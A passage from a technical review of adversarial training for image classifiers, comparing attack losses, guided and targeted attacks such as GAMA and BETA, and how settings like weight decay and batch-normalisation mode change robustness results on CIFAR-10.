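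Because the right cutoff for removing images is hard to find, Lee and colleagues keep them all and smooth each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) moves towards treating images equally for a different reason. In its theory, each attacked image has a weight that shrinks exponentially with its loss, which can leave almost all the weight in a batch of different images on the easiest ones. The method therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.001 inside the exponential, so that an image with a loss of 10 has a weight of 0.99, compared with 1 for an image with no loss.

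## Changing the loss that the attack climbs

SOVR and the weighting methods change how a network learns from an attacked image. They leave unchanged the loss that PGD climbs to produce that image, which is usually the same cross-entropy that the network trains on. An attack succeeds whenever the predicted label is wrong, but a count of errors has zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD needs a smooth loss instead. Training also needs a smooth loss, but the one that suits training may not suit the attack.

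Danskin's theorem gives a reason to use the same loss for the attack and for training. It lets the trainer treat the attacked image as fixed when computing an update, but only if that image maximizes the training loss. If the attack climbs a different loss, changing the weights also moves the point where the attack ends, and the usual update ignores how that movement affects the training loss. The theorem's assumptions already fail for real networks, so only experiments can show how much this matters.

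### Three losses on one set of logits

Let $z$ be the logits of the attacked image and $q$ its class probabilities, and let $p$ be the probabilities for the clean image. The three common attack losses are

$$\text{cross-entropy}=-\log q_y,\qquad \text{margin}=\max_{j\ne y}z_j-z_y,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The gradient of each loss with respect to the logits shows how hard the attack pushes each class. Cross-entropy pushes the true class down by $1-q_y$ and every wrong class up by its probability. The margin loss pushes the true class down and the strongest wrong class up by equal amounts, and does not push the others. KL pushes class $k$ by $q_k-p_k$, which reinforces whatever change the attack has made so far.

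Suppose the clean image has logits 2, 1 and 0, the first class is the true one, and a random start has raised the third logit to 0.5.

| Attack loss | Push on true class | Push on second class | Push on third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.371 | +0.231 | +0.140 |
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| KL | −0.037 | −0.014 | +0.050 |

All three attacks lower the true class's logit, but the margin attack pushes the input toward the second class, the KL attack toward the third, and the cross-entropy attack toward a mixture of the two. A small change that raised the second logit by 0.1 and lowered the third by 0.2 would increase the margin loss and decrease the KL and cross-entropy losses.

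The KL attack also does not use the label, so if the network misclassifies the clean image, the attack pushes the prediction away from the wrong answer and may correct it.

### Six combinations compared

Gowal and colleagues tried each of these attack losses with both standard adversarial training and TRADES. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The weaker test is PGD-40 on the margin loss, and the stronger is their usual suite of AutoAttack's PGD and MultiTargeted.

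| Training | Attack loss | Clean | PGD-40 | Stronger tests | PGD-40, extra images | Stronger tests, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 61.46 | 58.41 |
| Standard | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 59.49 | 56.89 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 61.53 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 61.25 | 58.98 |
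| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 61.11 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 61.37 | 57.82 |

Standard training with a margin attack has the highest PGD-40 accuracy of the six combinations, both with and without extra images. Under the stronger tests it loses 5.93 and 6.35 points, about twice as much as standard training with a cross-entropy attack, and ends up 2.01 and 3.23 points behind it. Gowal and colleagues take these drops as a sign of gradient masking. The margin attack reduces robustness less with TRADES, but it is still the worst of the three attacks.

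Standard training reaches its highest clean accuracy with the KL attack, but without extra images the attack also lowers robustness by more than two points. One would expect both effects from a weaker attack, and ignoring the label probably makes the KL attack weaker.

The best attack loss for TRADES may depend on the training data. Cross-entropy scores 0.85 points higher than the usual KL on CIFAR-10 alone, but 0.47 points lower with the extra images. The second gap is only about twice the spread between identical runs of standard training, so the reversal may be due to chance.

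### Why a good test attack can be a poor training attack

The margin attack's failure is surprising because the margin loss generally works better than cross-entropy in testing. Croce and Hein compared the two on 43 models. With the PGD variant that did best most often, average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. They also proposed a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. It was about as strong as the margin loss on average, but its worst failures were smaller. The margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than this loss did on some models, and never more than five points lower.

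*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was, on average, the most reliable single loss for testing models, but weaker than cross-entropy on some of them. Using both losses in the same run lowered accuracy by about another point.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain one such blind spot with a one-dimensional example. Here is a version with numbers. The attacker can choose any change $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes trail or lead the true class by

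$$z_1-z_y=-0.3+0.2\,\delta,\qquad z_2-z_y=-0.6-0.8\,\delta.$$

Only class 2 can ever win, and only when $\delta$ is below −0.75. At the clean image, however, class 1 is the runner-up.

| Attack from the clean image | End point | Largest wrong-class lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.2 | error |
| Margin over the strongest wrong class | 1 | −0.1 | correct |
| Margin over class 1 only | 1 | −0.1 | correct |
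| Margin over class 2 only | −1 | 0.2 | error |

The ordinary margin attack moves in the direction that favors class 1, which leads to the wrong end of the range. With a random start, it succeeds only if it starts below −0.3, which happens 35% of the time. Cross-entropy succeeds from every start because it also includes class 2, whose logit changes four times as fast. In the three-logit example for GAIRAT, cross-entropy went the wrong way, so neither loss is always better.

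A tester works with a fixed network and can cover such blind spots with restarts and a second loss. During training, the network can adapt to them. If the inner attack keeps ending at $\delta=1$, the update never penalizes the error at $\delta=-1$. The network can then reach a low training loss without removing the error, by keeping a harmless class as the runner-up near each image. Nobody has shown that this is why PGD-40 missed errors in Gowal's margin-trained networks, but it would produce the same pattern of results.

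The margin loss has a related fault because its two terms can conflict. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Imbalanced Gradients* that raising the wrong class's logit and lowering the true class's logit can require opposite changes to the same pixel. The attack then follows whichever gradient is larger, even if the smaller one would lead to a misclassification. An attack that only raised the strongest wrong logit fooled more images than one that used the whole margin loss on four published defences, but not on an ordinary adversarially trained network.

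### Guided adversarial training

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried to give the attack a better initial direction. Their test attack is GAMA, which Addepalli's group later used at large radii. It maximizes

$$\max_{j\ne y}q_j-q_y+\lambda\,\|q-p\|_2^2.$$

The first part is a margin between probabilities instead of logits. The second, the relaxation term, rewards any change in the prediction. Its gradient weights each class by $q_k-p_k$, the same difference as in the KL attack, so classes that have already moved are pushed further. The researchers compare this to momentum and argue that the term also smooths the loss surface early in the search, when a poor direction does the most harm.

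The relaxation term would distort the final result if it stayed, so GAMA reduces its weight $\lambda$ to zero early in the attack. In a 100-step attack, $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls evenly to zero over the first 25 steps, and the other 75 steps use only the margin loss. Like KL, the relaxation term has no gradient at the clean image, so GAMA starts from a random corner of the box, with every pixel moved up or down by the full radius.

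On a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, a single 100-step attack run reduced accuracy to 55.61% with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the logit margin, 53.94% with the probability margin and 53.29% with GAMA. With only ten steps, the usual number in training, GAMA's relaxation term did not help (accuracy was 54.96% with it and 54.87% without).

What did help at ten steps was a different update rule, Frank–Wolfe. At each step it moves the perturbation part of the way towards the corner that the gradient signs point to:

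$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L).$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the first step covers half the distance to that corner. The result always stays inside the box, so it needs no clipping to the radius. This version lowered accuracy to 54.27% in ten steps.

Guided adversarial training, or GAT, uses only one step, where the initial direction matters most. For each image it:

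1. adds noise of $\pm\varepsilon/2$ to every pixel value (on CIFAR-10);
2. takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ to raise cross-entropy plus $\lambda\|q-p\|_2^2$, and clips the result to the box;
3. trains the network on cross-entropy for the clean image plus $\lambda\|q-p\|_2^2$ for the attacked one.

For the attack in training, Sriramanan and colleagues replaced GAMA's margin loss with cross-entropy, because they wanted the same loss for the attack and the update and considered cross-entropy better for training. GAMA fades out the relaxation weight $\lambda$ over the attack's steps, which a one-step attack cannot do. During training, $\lambda$ instead rises, from 10 to 40 near the end for a ResNet-18, because the loss surface becomes more irregular. In every other update, the attack omits the relaxation term to make the training images more varied.

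For ten-step training, the group alternated TRADES's usual KL attack with GAMA's Frank–Wolfe version. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM from uniform noise | 82.83 | 46.03 | 43.12 |
| ResNet-18 | GAT, one step | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.67 | 46.96 | 44.57 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.73 | 52.16 | 48.75 |
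| ResNet-18 | TRADES with guided attacks | 81.32 | 53.22 | 49.62 |
| WRN-34-10 | GAT, one step | 85.17 | 55.10 | 50.27 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92 | 55.56 | 53.18 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES with guided attacks | 83.58 | 56.89 | 53.32 |

GAT's gain of 4.18 points over the older one-step method holds under AutoAttack, and on the ResNet-18 GAT also beats multi-step PGD. The gain is hard to credit to the attack alone, because the older method trains on the attacked images with cross-entropy, while GAT trains on clean images with a penalty, much as TRADES does. TRADES is therefore the closer comparison. On the ResNet-18, GAT scores 0.92 points higher than TRADES under PGD-500 but 1.45 points lower under AutoAttack.

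Guided attacks added 0.87 points to ten-step TRADES on the ResNet-18 and 0.14 on the wide network, where clean accuracy fell by 1.34 points. Sriramanan and colleagues call the multi-step improvement marginal and suggest that the lack of training data now limits multi-step training more than the strength of the attack does.

### Separate goals for the attacker and the defender

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) make a more basic objection to using the same loss for attack and defense. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximizes exactly what the defender minimizes. This would be the right problem if the loss were the number of errors. But they argue that replacing errors with cross-entropy is sound only for the defender.

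Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it during training also limits the error. Maximizing it in the attack may achieve nothing, because a correctly classified example can still have a high cross-entropy. This mismatch grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 nearly tied classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of about 6.9, while a wrong prediction in which the true class narrowly loses to a single rival, with a probability just under 50%, has a cross-entropy of only about 0.69.

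They also give an example with a small linear classifier whose logits are $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The input $(0,-1)$ belongs to the first class, and the attacker may move it up to 0.8 in any direction.

| Attack | New input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
| Maximize the margin over the third class | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

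The example depends on measuring the change as a straight-line distance. In a box of the same radius, cross-entropy would be highest at a corner, (0.8, −0.2) or (−0.8, −0.2), where the prediction is wrong, so both attacks would succeed. But the same kind of failure can occur in a box, as the GAIRAT example showed.

Robey and colleagues therefore give each player a separate objective. The attacker maximizes the margin loss, which is above zero exactly when the prediction is wrong. If the highest margin in the box is positive, the attack has found an adversarial example, and if it is not, none exists. The defender then minimizes cross-entropy on the image that the attacker found:

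$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big).$$

The case for this form is good, but they overstate the problem with the old one when they write that the usual substitution "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". Bringing the highest cross-entropy in the box close to zero would still rule out almost all adversarial examples. The new objective gives a tighter bound on the error, because the loss at the attacker's chosen image can't exceed the highest loss in the box. Friendly training also offered a tighter bound, but that did not make its networks more robust. The new guarantee, like the old one, depends on finding a true maximum, which PGD may miss.

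### BETA and its cost

The attack that follows from this argument is BETA, short for "best targeted attack". It works on each wrong class separately:

1. Keep one perturbation for each wrong class $j$.
2. At every step, change each perturbation to raise $z_j-z_y$ for its own class, and clip it to the box.
3. After the last step, keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

The network then trains on that image with cross-entropy. Attacking each class separately avoids the kink in the margin loss where the highest-scoring wrong class changes.

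BETA also multiplies the compute needed for training. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA require 90 gradients per image. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that each update takes as much compute as 183 forward passes, compared with 23 for ordinary ten-step training. CIFAR-100 would need 990 gradients per image, and ImageNet 9,990.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and compared the best and last checkpoints. All figures are percentages.

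| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | AutoAttack's PGD, best | AutoAttack's PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 48.41 | 41.55 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 43.94 | 42.56 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
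| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA's clearest benefit is that it almost eliminates robust overfitting, the loss of robustness late in training that affects the other methods. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-40 fell by 6.46 points with PGD training and by 0.22 with ten-step BETA. The fall for PGD training is smaller under AutoAttack's PGD, but those figures are odd, because the last PGD checkpoint is 42.62% accurate under that attack, which should be stronger, and 39.45% accurate under PGD-40. If we use each network's lowest accuracy, BETA still leads by almost five points at the last checkpoint.

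BETA's advantage in robustness disappears at the best checkpoint, where ten-step BETA and PGD training do equally well under AutoAttack's PGD. BETA's clean accuracy is 1.66 points higher, but that is not much more than the 1.2-point spread Gowal's group saw between identical runs of a larger network. Keeping the best checkpoint from PGD training therefore gives nearly the same result with about an eighth of the computation.

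Twenty-step BETA scores 3.29 points higher than PGD training under PGD-40 but only 0.91 points higher under AutoAttack's PGD, and it computes 18 times as many attack gradients.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong loss. They may be right, but their attack, BETA, also runs nine searches per image and keeps the most damaging perturbation. Their comparison doesn't include a cross-entropy attack with nine runs per image, so it can't separate the effects of the new loss and the wider search.

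BETA is more clearly successful as a test attack. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, one run of 30 steps per class came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack and was about five times faster on average. AutoAttack's targeted PGD did equally well or slightly better on all nine models with the same 30 steps. Since targeted PGD uses a different loss, BETA's strength in testing probably comes mostly from attacking each class separately. MultiTargeted had already done this in 2019, though it was used to test networks and was proved optimal only for linear or similarly well-behaved models.

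### How both margin results can hold

A margin attack damaged training in Gowal's experiments and did no visible harm in Robey's. The main difference is that Gowal's attack targeted whichever wrong class was strongest at each step, while BETA attacked all nine wrong classes. In the one-dimensional example, attacking every wrong class finds the error from any starting point, while following the strongest one misses it. Croce and Hein measured the same effect on published networks, using their rescaling-invariant loss. Targeting nine classes in turn beat five untargeted runs on nearly every CIFAR and ImageNet model they tried. The gap was 1.75 points on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 8.52 points on an MMA network.

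The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. Gowal and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of every run, and BETA has no real robustness advantage at the best checkpoint either. A method that mainly prevents late overfitting would have shown little benefit in their comparison.

The tests also differ. Gowal's margin-trained networks lost their lead only against a suite that included MultiTargeted with 200 steps and ten restarts. Robey and colleagues tested their trained networks with AutoAttack's PGD and a ten-step BETA attack, but not with all of AutoAttack. At its best checkpoint, the network trained with ten-step BETA scored 44.54% under the BETA attack and 44.32% under AutoAttack's PGD. The similar scores are mildly reassuring, although the network had trained on the BETA attack.

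### Attacks on internal features

An inner attack can also work without using labels. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, disturb how a whole batch of images is arranged inside the network. Their attack matches the clean images in the batch with the attacked ones at the lowest total cost. The cost of a match is one minus the cosine similarity of the network's outputs for the two images, taken before conversion to probabilities. The attack then changes all the images at once to raise the total cost, taking one step from a random start. Zhang and Wang hoped this approach would prevent label leaking and keep the attacked images from crowding around the current decision boundary.

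The reported gains were large. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 reached 90.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.5% under PGD-20, where the PGD-trained baseline reached 44.9%. The same table also gave reason for caution, because changing the test loss from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the new network's accuracy by eight points, to 62.4%, while the baseline's rose slightly.

Croce and Hein later tested the published network. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, its accuracy was 64.42% with cross-entropy, 48.96% with the loss that rescaling does not affect, and 37.29% when that loss targeted nine classes in turn. The full AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 36.64%, more than seven points below that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

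The scattering attack may not be the only cause, because Zhang and Wang also trained with strong label smoothing. When Ma and colleagues added the same amount of smoothing to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. They also tested with their own attack, which raises the wrong class's score and lowers the true class's score in separate runs before combining the two. Accuracy under that attack barely changed, going from 44.70% to 44.54%.

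## Training settings that outweigh the attack: the "Bag of Tricks" study

Label smoothing is one of many training settings that are unrelated to the inner attack but can change robust accuracy as much as a new attack does. Pang and colleagues measured the effects of these settings in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* because two earlier results disagreed. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) had reported much higher robustness for standard adversarial training than Mądry and colleagues had, even for networks that had trained to the end and overfitted. The two groups used nearly the same attack, so something else had to cause the difference.

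### Twenty-one recipes for one benchmark

Pang and colleagues collected the training settings of 21 CIFAR-10 methods from the papers and their code:

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Epochs | 30 to 300 |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 (four methods), 0.0002 (nine), 0.0005 (eight) |
| Training stopped early | two methods |

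Dynamic training used a weight decay of 0.0001, friendly training and MMA training used 0.0002, and curriculum training used 0.0005. If two of these methods differ in robustness, the cause could be the attack or the weight decay.

Each controlled test changes one setting from a default setup. The default trains for 110 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255, batches of 128, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at epochs 100 and 105, and the weight decay is 0.0005. Since robustness often falls late in training, the group kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy.

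### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each update. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, and leaving momentum aside, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L-\eta\lambda\,w.$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 shrinks each weight by 0.005% per update, or about 2% per epoch. A decay of 0.0001 shrinks it by about 0.4% per epoch. This small difference had a very large effect:

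| Network | Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.76 points, about three times the gain from adding LAS-AT's learned attack settings to PGD training on the same architecture. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.20 points, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would hardly notice that it mattered.

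The larger weight decay improved robustness partly by reducing overfitting. With a smaller decay, the networks learned faster at first but began to lose robustness sooner. For the two smaller values, Pang and colleagues therefore lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These networks then matched the clean accuracy of the one trained with the larger decay, but their robust accuracy was still lower. Pang and colleagues also plotted slices through the decision boundary and found that images lay further from it when the decay was 0.0005.

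Weight decay may also help partly because, in networks with batch normalisation, it acts like a higher learning rate. If a normalisation layer follows a layer of weights, multiplying all those weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Smaller weights then don't make the network simpler, but they do make each update larger relative to the weights. Halving the weights doubles their gradient, so the same learning rate changes them four times as much in relative terms.

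Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, provide an independent check. Their DS-Net combines four kinds of building block and learns how much weight to give each. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with five values of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.50 | 48.28 |
| 0.0004 | 85.00 | 49.69 |
| 0.0005 | 85.39 | 54.14 |
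| 0.0006 | 84.06 | 52.67 |
| 0.0007 | 83.75 | 49.69 |

The peak is again at 0.0005, and it is surprisingly sharp. Du and colleagues tested their networks one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, which may not be the best epoch for every weight decay value, so this choice may have made the peak sharper. In their main comparison, DS-Net beat its strongest rival by 1.53 points under PGD-20. With a weight decay of 0.0004, it would have scored 4.45 points lower and finished clearly behind that rival.

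Gowal and colleagues also found that a weight decay of 0.0005 worked best on a WRN-28-10, both with and without extra images. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

### Batch size, optimizer, label smoothing and activation

The other settings mostly mattered less. These are the changes in accuracy from the default recipe on the WRN-34-10, in points:

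| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 512, same learning rate | +0.22 | −6.43 | – |
| Batch of 512, learning rate four times as high | +0.40 | −1.11 | – |
| Adam instead of SGD | −5.07 | −4.06 | −5.67 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.53 | −0.16 | +0.51 |
| Stored batch-normalisation statistics during the attack | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |

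Large batches do worse mostly because the learning rate is too low for them. A batch of 512 gives a quarter as many updates per epoch as a batch of 128, and quadrupling the learning rate makes up for most of that. Gowal and colleagues, who also scaled the learning rate, found 512 better than 128 by 0.88 points on their WRN-28-10. There is therefore no single best batch size for CIFAR-10, but changing it without changing the learning rate can reduce robustness by more than most new attacks improve it.

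Adam, which adapts the step for each weight separately and is popular elsewhere in deep learning, did much worse here than SGD, as did its variant AdamW. But Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for the two, 0.0001. AdamW shrinks weights by the learning rate times the decay, so if they kept the default decay of 0.0005, it shrank them a thousand times less per update than SGD did at its initial rate. Given how much weight decay matters, that alone could explain a large drop in performance. Du and colleagues found an even bigger gap, with accuracy under PGD-20 of 54.14% for SGD and 40.76% for Adam. I would not conclude from either result that the optimizer itself is at fault.

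Moderate label smoothing raised robust accuracy by half a point to a point under strong attacks. Because smoothing can cause gradient masking, Pang and colleagues also ran PGD-1000 and SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. On a ResNet-18, smoothing of 0.2 raised robust accuracy by 0.43 points under PGD-1000 with the Carlini and Wagner loss and by 0.24 under SPSA. Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern. Smoothing of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points and smoothing of 0.2 raised it by 0.45, which is close to the spread between identical runs.

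Softplus, a smooth version of the usual activation function ReLU, helped small networks more than large ones. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.96% to 50.35%, but on wide networks the difference was half a point or less. Four of the other functions tested (ELU, CELU, SELU and Tanh) did much worse at the default weight decay, so the researchers trained them with a tenth of it. Comparing all the functions at the default would have made these four look worse than they are.

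These gains are not additive. With both softplus and label smoothing of 0.1, the WRN-34-10 reached 53.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.82 points above the default and no higher than with label smoothing of 0.2 alone.

### Batch normalisation while the attack runs

One of these settings, the batch-normalisation mode, is part of the attack's own code. In training mode, a batch-normalisation layer uses the current batch's statistics and updates its stored averages. In evaluation mode, which is also used for testing, it uses the stored averages and leaves them unchanged. The programmer has to choose a mode for the inner attack, and published code differs. TRADES uses evaluation mode, while the code from Mądry's and Rice's groups uses training mode.

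With PGD-10 in training mode, one update goes like this:

1. The network processes the batch at its random starting points to compute the first gradient. Every normalisation layer updates its stored averages.
2. The attack moves the images and the network processes them again. This happens ten times in all, and each pass updates the averages with half-finished adversarial examples.
3. The network processes the finished examples to compute the training loss, and the averages change an eleventh time.

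By default, each pass in the PyTorch library moves the stored averages a tenth of the way towards the current values. If every batch goes through eleven passes, the finished examples get only about 15% of the weight in the averages, and the half-finished ones get the other 85%. If the attack runs in evaluation mode, only the last pass updates the averages, so they are based only on finished examples.

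If the mean of a feature rises evenly from 1.0 at the start of the attack to 1.5 at the end, training mode would store about 1.30 and evaluation mode would store 1.5. Pang and colleagues argue that training mode blurs the statistics in this way, and recommend evaluation mode. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points.

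The blurring does occur, but it doesn't explain this result very well. In the example, the blurred value of 1.30 is closer to what clean images produce, so training mode should help on clean images. A mismatch between the attack and the training update may matter more. In evaluation mode, the attack computes its gradients on a network that uses stored statistics, while the update that follows uses the current batch's statistics. The attack therefore targets a slightly different network from the one being trained, which probably makes it a little weaker, and weaker attacks usually raise clean accuracy.

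Evaluation mode can also reduce robustness. When Pang and colleagues combined it with Softplus and label smoothing on the WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with training mode.

### How TRADES and standard training changed places

The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with 0.0005 and reported a gain of about four points under AutoAttack, but their detailed results show gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network, the radius and the normalisation mode.

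The gain over the TRADES group's released network is smaller. At a radius of 0.031, that network scored 53.08%, and five retuned networks averaged 54.28%. Pang and colleagues' reproduction with the old weight decay reached only 51.85%, more than a percentage point below the released network.

Even 1.2 points was a large difference at the time. "Bag of Tricks" lists the leading networks trained without extra data at 8/255, and the four from other work are within 0.9 points of each other, from 52.84% to 53.74%. Changing one setting put TRADES, a 2019 method, ahead of these later methods, with an average of 53.94% on a WRN-34-10 and a result of 54.39% on a WRN-34-20.

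Weight decay also helps to explain a disagreement about whether TRADES is better than standard PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that it was not. The best checkpoint of their ordinary PGD run scored 57.7% under PGD-20, compared with the 56.6% reported in the TRADES paper. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, the scores were 56.8% for PGD training and 55.0% for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES was better by 1.11 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 1.04 points with extra images.

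The results of Pang and colleagues contain both outcomes. These are AutoAttack accuracies for a WRN-34-10 at 8/255, with training mode during the attack:

| Weight decay | Standard training (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

In either row, where both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES is ahead by about two points. When the decays differ, standard training with the larger decay beats TRADES with the smaller one by 1.25 points, while the opposite pairing puts TRADES ahead by 5.11. Rice and colleagues had in effect made the first of these mismatched comparisons, because they trained their own network with 0.0005 and compared it with one trained with 0.0002. Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both.

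With the same settings, TRADES is more robust than standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower in both groups' tests. Which method is better depends on whether robustness or clean accuracy matters more. A slightly larger training radius let standard adversarial training match TRADES's robustness, but only on CIFAR-10.

### What a fair comparison takes

Using the same settings for every method avoids comparisons in which both the method and the settings differ, but the shared values may still suit one method better than another. For example, some activation functions needed a tenth of the usual weight decay. Each method therefore needs its own tuning, with a similar budget.

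Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, took this seriously. They adjust the decay at every update in proportion to the size of the loss gradient:

$$\lambda_t=c\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w\|}.$$

Adaptive weight decay keeps the pull of the weights towards zero at a constant fraction $c$ of the gradient's size. Up to twice as many values were tried for fixed decay as for adaptive decay. On a WRN-28-10, adaptive decay reached 50.03% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.19% for the best fixed value.

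That gain of almost five points was measured against a weak baseline. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% on the same architecture with ordinary fixed decay, and the learning-rate schedule probably explains much of the difference. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate along a smooth cosine curve. When Gowal and colleagues tried a cosine curve instead of two sudden drops, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. Ghiasi and colleagues also used seven attack steps instead of ten and held back a tenth of the training images. Adaptive decay may well make training less sensitive to a poor schedule, which would be useful, but tuning one setting thoroughly doesn't produce a strong baseline if another is poorly chosen.

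Several runs per method are necessary because many claimed gains are small. Gowal and colleagues saw a 0.23-point spread between identical runs. If that is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, and a half-point lead could easily be chance. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.15 points, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

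The checkpoint should be chosen on a validation set. In their TRADES comparison, Rice and colleagues used checkpoints chosen on the test set, and the TRADES result was chosen the same way. They then held out 1,000 training images to choose a checkpoint for a ResNet-18. The chosen network scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there. Choosing on the test set inflated this result by only 0.2 points, but that matters when the claimed gain is half a point. The attack used to choose the checkpoint also matters, as it did for friendly training, and Gowal and colleagues warn against relying on PGD-20 even for this.

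The final test needs AutoAttack or an equally strong attack, ideally run on all the test images. DS-Net led a rival by 1.53 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 1.26 points under AutoAttack. Du and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,250 images, an eighth of the test set, so the 1.26-point gap is uncertain by a point or more.

### The cost of tuning

All this takes a lot of computation. Trying five values of weight decay for two methods, with three runs each, takes 30 training runs. A ten-step run took Gowal and colleagues an hour and a half on 32 cores of specialised hardware, so at that rate, testing this one setting would take 45 hours.

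Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, had already concluded that no single set of hyperparameter values works everywhere, and proposed an automated search that maximises robustness while limiting the loss of clean accuracy to a fixed amount. The limit is sensible because a search for robustness alone could sacrifice clean accuracy.

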